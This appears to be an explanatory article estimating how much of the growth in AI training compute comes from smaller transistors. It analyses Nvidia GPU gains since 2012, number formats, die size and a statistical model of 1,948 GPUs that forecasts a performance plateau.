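# How much AI compute growth depends on smaller transistors

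## What AI compute is and how its growth is split into factors

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train and run AI systems. Nearly all of it is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers (matrices), and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one multiplication or one addition. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

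Over the same years, chipmakers kept shrinking the transistor, the tiny electrical switch that processors are built from. Smaller transistors help raise training compute, but developers can also raise it by buying more chips, running them for longer, using chips with more silicon, computing with shorter numbers, or using designs in which fewer transistors are needed for the same calculation. How fast training compute could grow if transistors stopped shrinking depends on how much each of these other sources has contributed so far and how much more each could contribute.

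### The training-compute identity

For any training run,

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × training time

where

number of chips = spending on chips ÷ price per chip.

A chip in this formula is an accelerator, a processor built or adapted for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is the chip's peak speed according to the maker's datasheet. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that a real run reaches. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses the same formula and takes 30% as a reasonable baseline for utilization.

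Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database of models, estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. Its developers reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, which peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes the chip averaged 30% of that peak, which gives about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each. When a developer publishes a model's design, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly, because it then doesn't have to guess what share of peak speed the chips reached. For a standard language model, the count is roughly six FLOP per parameter for each unit of training text.

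Epoch AI follows two conventions that affect any analysis using its training compute estimates. It counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, so a developer who switches to 16-bit numbers and doubles the operations per second records twice the training compute, although each operation is less precise. It also requires the chip's peak speed to match the number format used in training. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's matrix circuits, and those omissions alone could change the estimate fourfold.

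Accounts of growth reasonably give utilization little attention. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, and Epoch AI's direct measurements ranged from 30% to 75% for most model designs. It cannot exceed 100%, so a run at 30% can improve at most about threefold. Utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with usable estimates, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its breakdown because the sample and the trend are both so small.

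Substituting the second line of the identity into the first gives training compute = spending × price-performance × utilization × time, where price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of hardware. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, but a fixed budget bought seventeen times as much computing power with about a sixth as many chips. Spending here has to mean the purchase price of the hardware, which outlasts a single training run. The median leading chip since the V100 was still training frontier models 3.9 years after its release.

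### Process nodes and density

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, sold under a name such as "5 nm" or "N2". The number once referred to the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off, but it no longer refers to any physical dimension. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law*, Intel's Mark Bohr said of his company's 32 nm generation, "I can't point to the one dimension that's 32 nm". Gwennap's *Nanometer Nonsense* criticizes both leading contract manufacturers for letting customers describe a 5 nm process as 4 nm. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* accordingly lists 4N and 4NP alongside N5.

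*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (Always Be Curious, 2026) gives the physical dimensions of N2, today's "2 nanometre" node, as 48 nm between the centres of neighbouring gates and 22 nm between the centres of neighbouring wires. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small blocks of a few transistors each. A cell at N2 is about 132 nm high, the width of six wires with their spacing, and gate spacing largely sets its width. Cell height and width together determine how many transistors fit on a square millimetre. This figure, transistor density, remains meaningful even though node names don't match physical dimensions. In 2020, H.-S. Philip Wong and co-authors proposed a density metric to replace gate length, which they called "all but obsolete" as a yardstick (abstract reprinted in EEJournal).

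However, dimensional scaling, which means making transistors and wires smaller, is only one way to make a chip denser. On the roadmap of imec, a Belgian chip research centre, gate spacing falls only from 48 to 39 nm between the N2 node and the much later A3 node, and Tom's Hardware points out that it does not change at all from A10 to A5. Cell height falls from 132 to about 50 nm between N2 and A3, so cell area shrinks to less than a third. Most of that reduction comes from height, in part because the roadmap stacks one transistor on top of another.

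### What shrinking once gave, and what faded

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when a chipmaker shrinks every dimension of a transistor and lowers its voltage in proportion. If each dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its old length, a transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. Each one switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip's clock, which paces its operations, can run 1.4 times as fast. The energy of one switch is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the gate holds at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, so each switch uses about a third of the energy. The chip therefore draws the same power per square millimetre as before, because the extra transistors and faster switching offset the energy saved on each switch.

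In practice, manufacturers kept chips at 5 volts through the late 1980s, and power density kept rising even after voltage began to fall, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012). *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that power density rose thirtyfold over the previous two decades. It attributes the rise mainly to designers doubling clock frequency each generation, well beyond what faster transistors alone allowed.

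Then, from the 130 nm generation on, Horowitz and colleagues observed that supply voltage had scaled "slowly, if at all". A transistor has a threshold voltage below which it counts as off, but a little current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops. The rate of that growth depends on temperature, which shrinking the transistor doesn't change. This limits how low the threshold can go, and once it can't go lower, reducing the supply voltage saves energy only by making the transistor slower. The table shows what the same shrink yields with and without Dennard's falling voltage, assuming a fixed clock in the second case.

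| Effect of shrinking lengths to 0.7 | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage and clock stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 2× | 2× |
| Clock speed | 1.4× | 1× |
| Energy per switch | about 0.35× | 0.7× |
| Operations per second per mm² | 2.8× | 2× |
| Power per mm² | 1× | 1.4× |

Clock speed was the first benefit of smaller transistors to stop improving; the magazine Asterisk dates its plateau to 2004. Energy per operation still improves, but too slowly to offset the extra transistors, so power now limits chip design. Cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28 nm node in 2011, according to figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies that Asterisk reproduces. Density has held up best, but each new node now adds much less than the traditional doubling. For N2, the manufacturer TSMC claims 15% more speed or 30% less power, and a little over 1.15 times the density,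 as the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports.

This affected AI less than most computing. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two circuits running at half speed use less energy than one running at full speed, if the work divides neatly between them. Matrix multiplication is among the easiest computations to divide, so AI chip designers could use extra transistors to add arithmetic units that work in parallel instead of raising the clock speed.

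### Bigger dies, packages and shorter numbers

A chip's speed in FLOP/s equals its silicon area × transistor density × FLOP/s per transistor. Only density measures how tightly the manufacturer packs transistors.

A single die, the piece of silicon that a manufacturer cuts from a wafer, has a maximum area because lithography machines print its pattern by projecting light onto the wafer, and one exposure covers a limited area. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, gives this reticle limit as about 858 square millimetres. Until a die reaches this limit, a designer can add FLOP/s by enlarging it without changing the transistors, but a larger die uses more silicon and is more likely to be ruined by a defect.

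Advanced packaging gets around the limit on die size by joining several dies so closely that they work as one chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), also places stacks of fast memory right beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that four designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. The memory matters as much as the extra silicon, because processors that wait for data have low utilization. By Epoch AI's count, memory bandwidth has doubled only about every four years, while peak computing speed has doubled every 2.3 years. Because a package of several dies counts as one chip, putting two dies in a package doubles the FLOP/s per chip. It also uses twice the silicon, and if the price doubles too, price-performance stays the same.

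A number format sets how many bits represent a number and how they are divided between its size and its digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less exact, but neural networks tolerate that surprisingly well. The circuits for shorter formats are smaller and faster and use less power, and as a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles a chip's throughput. A peak speed therefore means little without its format. It also matters whether the figure assumes sparsity, the skipping of multiplications by zero, which doubles the advertised speed of recent Nvidia chips on suitable data. Common formats are already down to 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

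### Sharing out a product

When several factors multiply to produce growth, each factor's percentage share of the total gain depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose a chip becomes ten times as fast because one change made it five times as fast and another doubled its speed. If the fivefold change is counted first, the doubling raises speed from 5 to 10 and seems to account for five of the nine units gained, or more than half. If the doubling is counted first, it raises speed from 1 to 2 and seems to account for only one of the nine units, even though the chip is the same.

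Logarithms remove the problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log 10 = log 5 + log 2, or 1 = 0.70 + 0.30.

When a fivefold improvement and a doubling combine into a tenfold gain, the fivefold improvement gets 70% of the gain and the doubling 30%, regardless of their order. A factor's log share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain, and the base of the logarithm makes no difference. A factor that got worse has a negative share. If designers multiplied the arithmetic units by 20 but halved the clock speed, the net gain would be tenfold, with shares of 130% and −30%. Epoch AI applies the same rule to yearly growth rates when it divides the growth of training compute among its sources.

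A factor's log share differs from the fraction of the final speed that would be lost without it. If a chip is ten times as fast as the original, a doubling has a log share of 30%, but removing it would halve the final speed, leaving the chip five times as fast as the original.

### The factors interact

Taking logarithms turns factors that multiply into shares that add up, but it doesn't show what each factor would have achieved alone. For example, a denser process alone might make a chip 1.5 times as fast, and a new design on the old process might make it twice as fast, while the two together make it four times as fast because the new design needs room that only the denser process provides. The process's log share of the fourfold gain is 29% if measured by what it adds to the old design, and 50% if measured by what it adds to the new one. Both figures are defensible, and they differ because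 the effect of the process depends on the design.

A shorter number format shrinks each multiplier, but FLOP/s rises only if the designer fills the freed area with more multipliers and keeps them supplied with data. When Epoch AI compared speeds on the same accelerators, FP16 with dedicated matrix circuits ran on average about eight times as fast as plain FP32, although halving the bits alone should only about double the speed. Epoch AI attributes the rest to other changes, including matrix instructions (single commands that carry out a whole small matrix multiplication) and more efficient data handling. Those changes arrived together, and no datasheet lists how much each one contributed.

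The share of growth credited to a new process also depends on how the chip designer uses it. With TSMC's figures for N2, a designer who takes the speed gain gets about 1.15 × 1.15, or 1.32 times the computation from the same area, and has to supply about 15% more power. One who takes the power saving gets 1.15 times the computation and cuts power by about a fifth. In a comparison of peak speeds, the same process would account for a 32% gain in the first case and a 15% gain in the second. Similarly, utilization tends to fall as a cluster grows because the chips spend more time exchanging data.

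An IEEE Spectrum article on the prospect of a trillion-transistor GPU says that each layer of a computer system, from software down to devices, "acts as a multiplier", and that transistor technology enabled the advances in the layers above. If transistors did enable those advances, any log share for transistors is too low, because some of the growth credited to design is due to transistors. But design choices also have large effects of their own. After adjusting for differences in manufacturing technology, Horowitz and colleagues found that commercial processors from two decades still differed more than tenfold in the energy they used per operation.

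The best evidence comes from cases where some factors changed while others stayed nearly constant, and eight cases come close to this. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2012 share a maker, but both their manufacturing process and their design changed. A model fitted to 1,948 GPUs relates speed to transistor size across many designs. Tests of number formats and matrix instructions compare speeds on the same chip, so the process does not vary. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin generations isolate the effect of using more silicon per package. Bitcoin miners and Google's TPUs show the gain from specialized circuits, and Huawei's Ascend chips show what a designer can do without the newest process. Frontier training runs since 2018 separate the effect of better chips from that of more chips and longer runs, and a projection to 2040 assumes no further shrinking.

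## Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2012: a 5,000-fold gain counted two ways

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has for several years shown a chart of how fast one Nvidia GPU can run a trained AI model, with his estimate of where the gains came from. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, the chart ran from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100 of 2022, at 4,000 trillion. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) splits this thousandfold gain into four approximate factors: 16× from shorter number formats, 12.5× from complex instructions (matrix instructions and simpler ones of the same kind), 2.5× from the move from a 28 nm to a 5 nm process, and 2× from sparsity. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt), Nvidia's own account of the talk, gives the same four figures.

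*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), presented in November 2024 at a National Academies workshop on data-centre electricity use, extends the chart to the B200, Nvidia's flagship of that year. At 20,000 trillion operations per second, the B200 is about 5,000 times as fast as the K20X. Dally raises the factor for number formats to 32×, because the B200 can compute with 4-bit numbers, and the factor for process to 3×. He also adds 2× for die size, because the B200 joins two dies into one GPU. The five factors multiply to 4,800, which is close to 5,000 given that he marks his figures as approximate.

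| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Log share | K20X to B200 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Die size | none | 0% | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

Process improvements account for 13% of the gain on a log scale in both counts. From the H100 to the B200, their cumulative contribution rose from 2.5× to 3×, a factor of 1.2, while the new number format and the second die each contributed a factor of 2. Process improvements therefore account for 12% of that step on the same scale.

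These are round numbers, and Dally has some interest in crediting design because his employer designs chips and pays another company to manufacture them. The slides don't show how he derived them. The 12.5× for complex instructions is what remains after dividing 1,000 by the other three factors, so he may have found it by elimination. But his energy figures do support a gain of about that size. On a 45 nm process, a single 16-bit multiply-and-add (two operations) uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the arithmetic and another 30 for fetching and decoding the instruction and its data. A matrix instruction uses those 30 picojoules only once, plus 110 more to perform 128 operations. That is 1.1 picojoules per operation instead of 15.8, a 14-fold saving.

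Dally gave much the same account in Singapore in May 2026. According to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a third-party transcript of the lecture, the total was still 5,000×, with 32× from number formats and 3× from process. The main new figure was for instruction overhead, the energy used to fetch and decode instructions. It now equals about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic in the GPUs Nvidia ships, down from 16% for the 8-bit matrix instruction in the earlier slides. Eliminating it would save only about a tenth of the energy, so the second-largest factor on the list can contribute little more. NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "Increasingly, more of the gains are coming from architecture rather than process technology."

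In the lecture, Dally said he had used performance per watt to decide how much of the gain to credit to process, a detail missing from the slides. Judging by the process names, moving from 28 nm to 4 nm should have given about 7×, but he called those numbers "a little bit made up". The dimension he considers important is metal pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires, which shrank by slightly less than 3×.

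### What the headline speed counts

The chart's axis is labelled in 8-bit operations, but each point uses whatever format gave that chip its highest speed. The K20X's figure is for FP32, because Nvidia had built the chip for graphics and scientific computing and anyone using it for AI had to compute in 32 bits. The B200's figure, at the end of the chart, is for FP4 with sparsity, so it counts operations on 4-bit numbers, only half of which the chip performs.

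The next table compares the headline speeds with two more consistent measures. All speeds are in trillions of operations per second. The K20X's speed comes from NVIDIA (2013), most of the P100 and V100 figures come from Epoch AI, and the later chips' dense speeds (those without sparsity) come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*.

| GPU | Release | Headline speed | Format of the headline | Dense 16-bit speed | FP32 speed |
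|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 | none (used FP32) | 3.95 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 | 21 | 11 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | FP16, matrix circuits | 125 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 8-bit integer, sparse | 312 | 19.5 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | FP8, sparse | 990 | 67 |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | FP4, sparse | 2,250 | 75 |

Developers have mostly trained large models on dense 16-bit numbers, and by that measure the gain from the K20X to the B200 is about 570×, a ninth of the headline figure. Removing sparsity halves the B200's speed, and going back from 4 to 16 bits divides it by four. The remaining 1.1× arises because the headline figure uses a 1,200-watt B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion operations per second, while the usual 1,000-watt version reaches 18,000 trillion. Training in dense FP8 on the 1,000-watt version gives 4,500 trillion, 1,140 times the K20X's speed.

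These choices change the apparent pace of progress a lot. Over just over eleven years, the headline speed doubled about every 11 months, dense 16-bit speed about every 15 months, and FP32 speed about every 32 months.

Nvidia also uses sparse speeds when it advertises hardware for training. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists a training speed of 720,000 trillion FLOP/s for a rack of 72 B200s, or 10,000 trillion for each GPU. That is the rack's FP8 speed with sparsity. In dense 16-bit arithmetic it reaches 180,000 trillion, a quarter as much. Sparsity doubles the hardware's speed only if two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns) are zero. A developer can prune a finished model to fit that pattern, but keeping the weights in it during training is much harder because they are still changing.

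The FP4 figure is more defensible for inference. Tirumala and Wong report that an Nvidia model with 340 billion parameters scored 81.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, in both a 16-bit format and FP4. But memory bandwidth has grown much less than arithmetic speed. The K20X could read 250 gigabytes per second from memory and the B200 can read 8,000, a 32-fold gain. Counted in numbers instead of bytes, the gain is 256-fold, because a 4-bit number takes up an eighth of the space of a 32-bit one, but this is still far below 5,000.

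How much this matters depends on what the model is doing. When a language model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens (pieces of text) at once and uses each weight many times, so arithmetic limits its speed. When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time and has to read all its weights for each one. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* records Dally's explanation that, for a single user, the chip then uses each weight it fetches in just one multiplication. A 5,000-fold faster chip therefore does not write one person's answer 5,000 times as fast. Operators can serve many users together so that each reading of the weights is used for all of them, but each user then waits longer.

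Software also affects usable speed. Nvidia had about a week to prepare the H100 for its first round of MLPerf, an independent benchmark, and six months later the same hardware ran between 2.5 and 3 times as fast on better-tuned code. Dally's 2023 slides show a similar gain for the A100, whose MLPerf training speed rose by up to 2.5× in two and a half years through software alone. Peak speed stayed the same in both cases, so comparing peaks understates the progress users saw in some years and overstates it in others.

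### Counting transistors instead

Another way to measure manufacturing's contribution is to compare the chips' transistor counts and die areas. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the K20X with 7.08 billion transistors on a die of 561 square millimetres. Tirumala and Wong give Nvidia's own figures for four later chips.

| GPU | Process | Transistors (billions) | Silicon area (mm²) | Density (millions per mm²) | FP32 speed per billion transistors |
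|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 28 nm | 7.08 | 561 | 12.6 | 0.56 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 21 | 815 | 26 | 0.76 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54 | 826 | 65 | 0.36 |
| H100 | 4N | 80 | 814 | 98 | 0.84 |
| B200 | 4NP | 208 | just over 1,600 | about 130 | 0.36 |

The B200 has 29 times as many transistors as the K20X, with 2.9 times the silicon area and about 10 times the density. Density would have risen about 50-fold under the traditional form of Moore's law, a doubling every two years. The actual tenfold rise is still more than three times the gain Dally credits to process technology.

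To see what the extra transistors did, it helps to hold the number format fixed. FP32 speed rose from 3.95 to 75 trillion FLOP/s, or 19×. (Sources differ on the B200. Epoch AI lists 62 trillion, and the 1,200-watt version reaches 90 trillion, so the gain could be anywhere from 16× to 23×.) Using the identity from the previous section,

19× = 2.9 (area) × 10.3 (density) × 0.65 (FLOP/s per transistor).

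On a log scale, area accounts for 36% of the gain, density for 79% and FLOP/s per transistor for −15%. With the format fixed at FP32, the gain came from having more transistors, and the B200 gets less speed from each one than the K20X did.

The FP32 figure counts only the chip's general-purpose units. Since the V100, Nvidia has also devoted transistors to matrix circuits, which add nothing to that figure, so it doesn't show that the designers got worse at FP32. The changes from chip to chip show how much these design choices matter. The A100 had 2.6 times the transistors of the V100 but only 1.2 times the FP32 speed, while the H100 had 1.5 times the transistors of the A100 and 3.4 times the FP32 speed. According to AnandTech, matrix speed in double precision (the 64-bit numbers that scientific computing needs) fell in the latest generation, from 67 trillion FLOP/s on the H100 to 40 trillion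 on the B200, although the number of transistors rose 2.6-fold. FP32 speed therefore follows the transistor count only loosely, and a handful of chips from one company is too small a sample to establish the exact relationship.

### Why process gets 3× in one count and 10× in the other

FP32 speed gives a second way to split the headline gain. On the 1,000-watt B200, dense FP4 on the matrix circuits runs at 9,000 trillion operations per second, 120 times as fast as FP32 on the general-purpose units. Sparsity doubles the FP4 speed. The two splits compare as follows.

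| Part of the gain | Dally's factors | Specification sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Better process and more silicon | 3 × 2 = 6× | 19× (FP32 speed) |
| Shorter formats and complex instructions | 32 × 12.5 = 400× | 120× (FP4 over FP32 on the B200) |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Product | 4,800× | 4,560× |

The two counts give nearly the same total but differ in where a factor of about three belongs. Dally credits it to number formats and instructions, while in the specification sheets it appears as FP32 speed.

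Most of the gap between Dally's 3× and the tenfold rise in density arises because he measures process gains by performance per watt. At a fixed voltage, a shrink improves density much more than energy per switch. If every length had shrunk by a factor of just under three, as the metal pitch did, nearly nine times as many transistors would fit in the same area, close to the actual tenfold rise. The energy per switch would fall a little under threefold, close to Dally's 3×. The match is partly luck, because voltage fell somewhat between 28 nm and 4 nm and different parts of the transistor shrank at different rates.

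Power explains why the difference was credited to design. The B200 has 29 times as many transistors as the K20X, and by Dally's figure each switch uses about a third of the energy. If the B200's transistors switched as often as the K20X's did, it would draw about 2,300 watts. It draws 1,000, so its average transistor must switch less than half as often. Nvidia had more transistors than it could keep busy with 32-bit arithmetic within that power limit. Short formats and matrix instructions cut the energy per operation, so the chip could perform far more operations on the same power, and the denser process provided room for the circuits. Dally credits that whole gain to formats and instructions, but it would be just as fair to say that part of it required the higher density.

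Which measure is better depends on what would have limited a designer still using the old process. At the K20X's density, the B200's 208 billion transistors would cover about 16,500 square millimetres, or 19 dies at the reticle limit instead of two. Running them at the B200's speed would take around 3,000 watts. Better packaging and cooling could overcome some of this, at extra expense, but a designer on 28 nm would need about ten times the B200's silicon area as well as three times its power, so the 3× understates what the newer process is worth to that designer.

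### The 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency

In his 2024 slides, Dally also claims a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency over the same twelve years, again without a derivation. The figure seems to be the speed gain divided by the growth in power. NVIDIA's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* specifies 235 watts for the K20X, and AnandTech gives 1,000 watts for the B200, which is 4.3 times as much. If that ratio is rounded to 4, dividing 5,000 by it gives 1,250.

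Published specifications give a slightly lower number, because 20,000 trillion operations per second is the speed of the 1,200-watt version. Dividing each version's speed by its own power gives a gain of about 1,070× for the 1,000-watt B200 and 990× for the 1,200-watt one. For dense 16-bit arithmetic the gain is about 134×, roughly an eighth of the sparse FP4 gain, and this is the better figure for estimating the electricity needed for training.

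In FP32, efficiency rose only about 4.5×. This is a useful check on the process factor because the format didn't change, so the gain can come only from the process and from better design of the same kind of arithmetic. The gain is a little above 3×, as it should be if Dally's estimate is about right. The check is rough, since a B200 doing only FP32 arithmetic may not draw its full 1,000 watts.

The efficiency claim also shows that Dally's list of factors is incomplete. A second die doubles both speed and power, so it leaves efficiency unchanged. The other four factors multiply to 2,400×. If all four were savings in energy per operation, as the process factor is by his own definition, efficiency should have risen by that much, about twice what he claims. The difference came from extra power. Each of the B200's dies is about 1.4 times the size of the K20X's and draws about 1.5 times as much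 power per square millimetre. Together with the second die, that accounts for the 4.3-fold rise in power. Dally's list includes only the second die, so about 2× of what he credits to formats, instructions, process and sparsity came from larger dies and more power per square millimetre. His figures are too rounded to show which of the four includes this gain.

### How much of the gain belongs to smaller transistors

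The log share of process depends on which speed one considers and on whether process counts as 3× or as 10×.

| Gain from K20X to B200 | Share if process gave 3× (energy) | Share if process gave 10× (density) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000× (sparse FP4) | 13% | 27% |
| 570× (dense 16-bit) | 17% | 37% |
| 19× (FP32) | 37% | 79% |

The middle row is the most relevant to training compute because it is closest to how developers have used these chips. On that basis, smaller transistors account for between a sixth and somewhat more than a third of the gain in speed per GPU. I put more weight on the upper end for the period since 2012, because the new circuits needed the space that smaller transistors freed.

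 The bottom row describes a chip that its designers never adapted to AI, and there the process matters most.

Even the lowest share in the table could still mean a large effect, because a B200 that needed three times as much energy per operation would be only a third as fast on the same power.

The choice of headline figure also affects how much of the growth in training compute better chips can explain. Dally estimates that the training compute of leading models rose about ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the frontier models of 2024. In the Singapore lecture he divided this by the 5,000× gain per GPU and concluded that the remaining 2,000× had come from running many GPUs in parallel. But the 5,000× figure is based on a speed for sparse 4-bit inference, not training. Dividing by the dense 16-bit gain of 570× leaves about 17,500× for additional GPUs and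 longer runs. On a log scale, the share of the growth due to faster chips then falls from about 53% to 39%. These shares are approximate because the endpoints don't match exactly. AlexNet's two GPUs were a generation older than the K20X, and the models of 2024 trained mostly on GPUs older than the B200.

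## A statistical model of 1,948 GPUs and its forecast of a plateau

Dally's factors describe one company's flagship GPUs, which it redesigned for AI over the period he measures. Smaller transistors play a much larger role in a study of GPUs of every kind. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu fit a statistical model to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and conclude that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all the progress in GPU speed over those years. They forecast that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, because transistors can't shrink much further.

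### How the model works

The model covers the peak FP32 speed of a GPU's cores, which are its general-purpose arithmetic units. It leaves out matrix circuits. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu started with 21 features that might affect speed and dropped those that correlated weakly with it, changed erratically over time or had no direct causal effect on it. The six that remained were core count, process size, clock speed, and the memory's capacity, clock speed and bandwidth. Process size here is the number in the node's name, such as 28 nm.

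They then tested how well different combinations of the six features account for speed, with everything on a log scale. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in speed that a combination accounts for. BIC is a score that penalizes each added feature. A lower BIC is better.

| Features | R² | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Process size | 0.508 | 2,708 |
| Core count | 0.936 | −1,281 |
| Core count and process size | 0.950 | −1,753 |
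| All six | 0.968 | −1,665 |

Core count and process size together have the best BIC, and the fitted equation is

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm).

Doubling the core count is therefore associated with 1.9 times the speed, and halving the process size at the same core count with 1.3 times. In two more regressions, which fit each feature against time, core count doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years.

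### What the fit says about transistors

Multiplying each coefficient by the growth of its feature implies that speed rises about 34% a year. In log terms, cores account for 80% of that growth and process size for 20%. The share from process size on its own is only a little higher than Dally's 13%.

The high R² is also less informative than it looks, because a GPU's peak FP32 speed is its number of cores, times two operations per cycle, times its clock speed. The H100 has 16,896 cores, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), so its 67 trillion FLOP/s implies a clock speed of just under 2 GHz. A regression of speed on core count mostly reproduces this formula. Time accounts for only 41% of the variation in core count, so much of the variation the model explains is between cheap and expensive GPUs of the same year.

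At a fixed core count, a smaller process can raise peak speed only through the clock. The evidence suggests that the clock did contribute, although Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treat it as a minor factor. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, found that GPU clocks had tripled from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, and the 1,948 GPUs come from a dataset based on theirs. Over the 15 years the model covers, process size fell about ninefold, which corresponds to a 2.4-fold gain in speed under the fitted equation. That is close enough to a tripling to suggest that the process term mostly reflects increases in clock speed.

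Sun and colleagues call clock speed the most important driver of GPU performance, but that is hard to reconcile with their own figures. The fastest GPU of 2019 reached about 16 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 0.35 trillion for Nvidia's first data-centre GPU in 2007. On a log scale, tripling the clock speed would account for only 29% of that gain, so more cores must account for most of the rest.

The contribution of smaller transistors therefore depends on how chips fit the extra cores. Cores and transistors per chip both doubled about every 2.7 years, so a typical core used about as many transistors in 2021 as in 2006. Designers can add transistors by using a denser process or a larger die, so the core count alone doesn't measure the contribution of smaller transistors. The average die about doubled in area over a decade, while transistor counts rose about 13-fold at the trend rate. Density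 therefore rose six- to sevenfold, which accounts for about 73% of the growth in cores on a log scale. With the model's process term included, smaller transistors account for nearly 80% of the gain in FP32 speed.

This is almost exactly the share that density had in the FP32 comparison of the K20X and the B200. The match is partly luck, since die areas and clocks changed differently in the two samples. But it explains most of the disagreement with Dally, because the model covers only gains in the cores' FP32 speed, while most of Dally's list consists of short formats, matrix instructions and sparsity.

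Hobbhahn and Besiroglu give a different argument for leaving die area out of the model, which seems to contain an arithmetic error. They say that the number of cores doubles every 2.70 years while the area of a transistor halves only every 3.23 years, so the core count must already include the growth of dies. But if process size halves every 4.76 years, its square halves every 2.38 years, which is faster than cores grew. Taken literally, this would mean that density grew faster than the number of transistors, and so dies shrank. In fact dies grew, probably because node names exaggerate gains in density, by a factor of nearly five between the K20X and the B200.

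### Where the plateau comes from

The forecast extends the trends in process size and core count until each reaches a limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assume that process size cannot go below 0.7 nm, which is close to the size of a silicon atom and to the thinnest part of an experimental transistor from 2020. They put most of the probability for the limit between 0.7 nm and 3 nm.

After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on the same silicon by building each core from fewer transistors. The lowest count in the dataset is about 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest among GPUs used for AI is about 2.4 million. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expect the limit to be somewhere near this range. The H100 has about 4.7 million transistors per core, so redesigning its cores could multiply their number by between two and eight before reaching the limit.

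The forecast uses 1,000 sampled combinations of limits and growth rates for the fastest GPUs, whose speed doubles every 2.69 years in the data. In the median case, shrinking ends in 2030 and the number of transistors per core reaches its minimum in 2033, after which speed stays flat. The forecast gives transistor size a larger role than the regression does, because it implies that all other sources of FP32 speed would run out about three years after shrinking ends.

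The forecast ceiling is less certain than the dates suggest. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu applied the same method to the median GPU, its performance levelled off at 300 to 5,000 trillion FLOP/s. This is above their forecast for the fastest GPUs, so the two forecasts can't both be right. The median GPU had been improving faster, and the model extended that trend. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu consider the median result an overestimate and trust the forecast for the fastest GPUs more. Their paper also cites a 2021 analysis by the writer Veedrac, who thought density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can stack circuits cheaply. By comparison, the forecast ceiling is only about 3 to 26 times the speed of the fastest Nvidia GPU of 2020.

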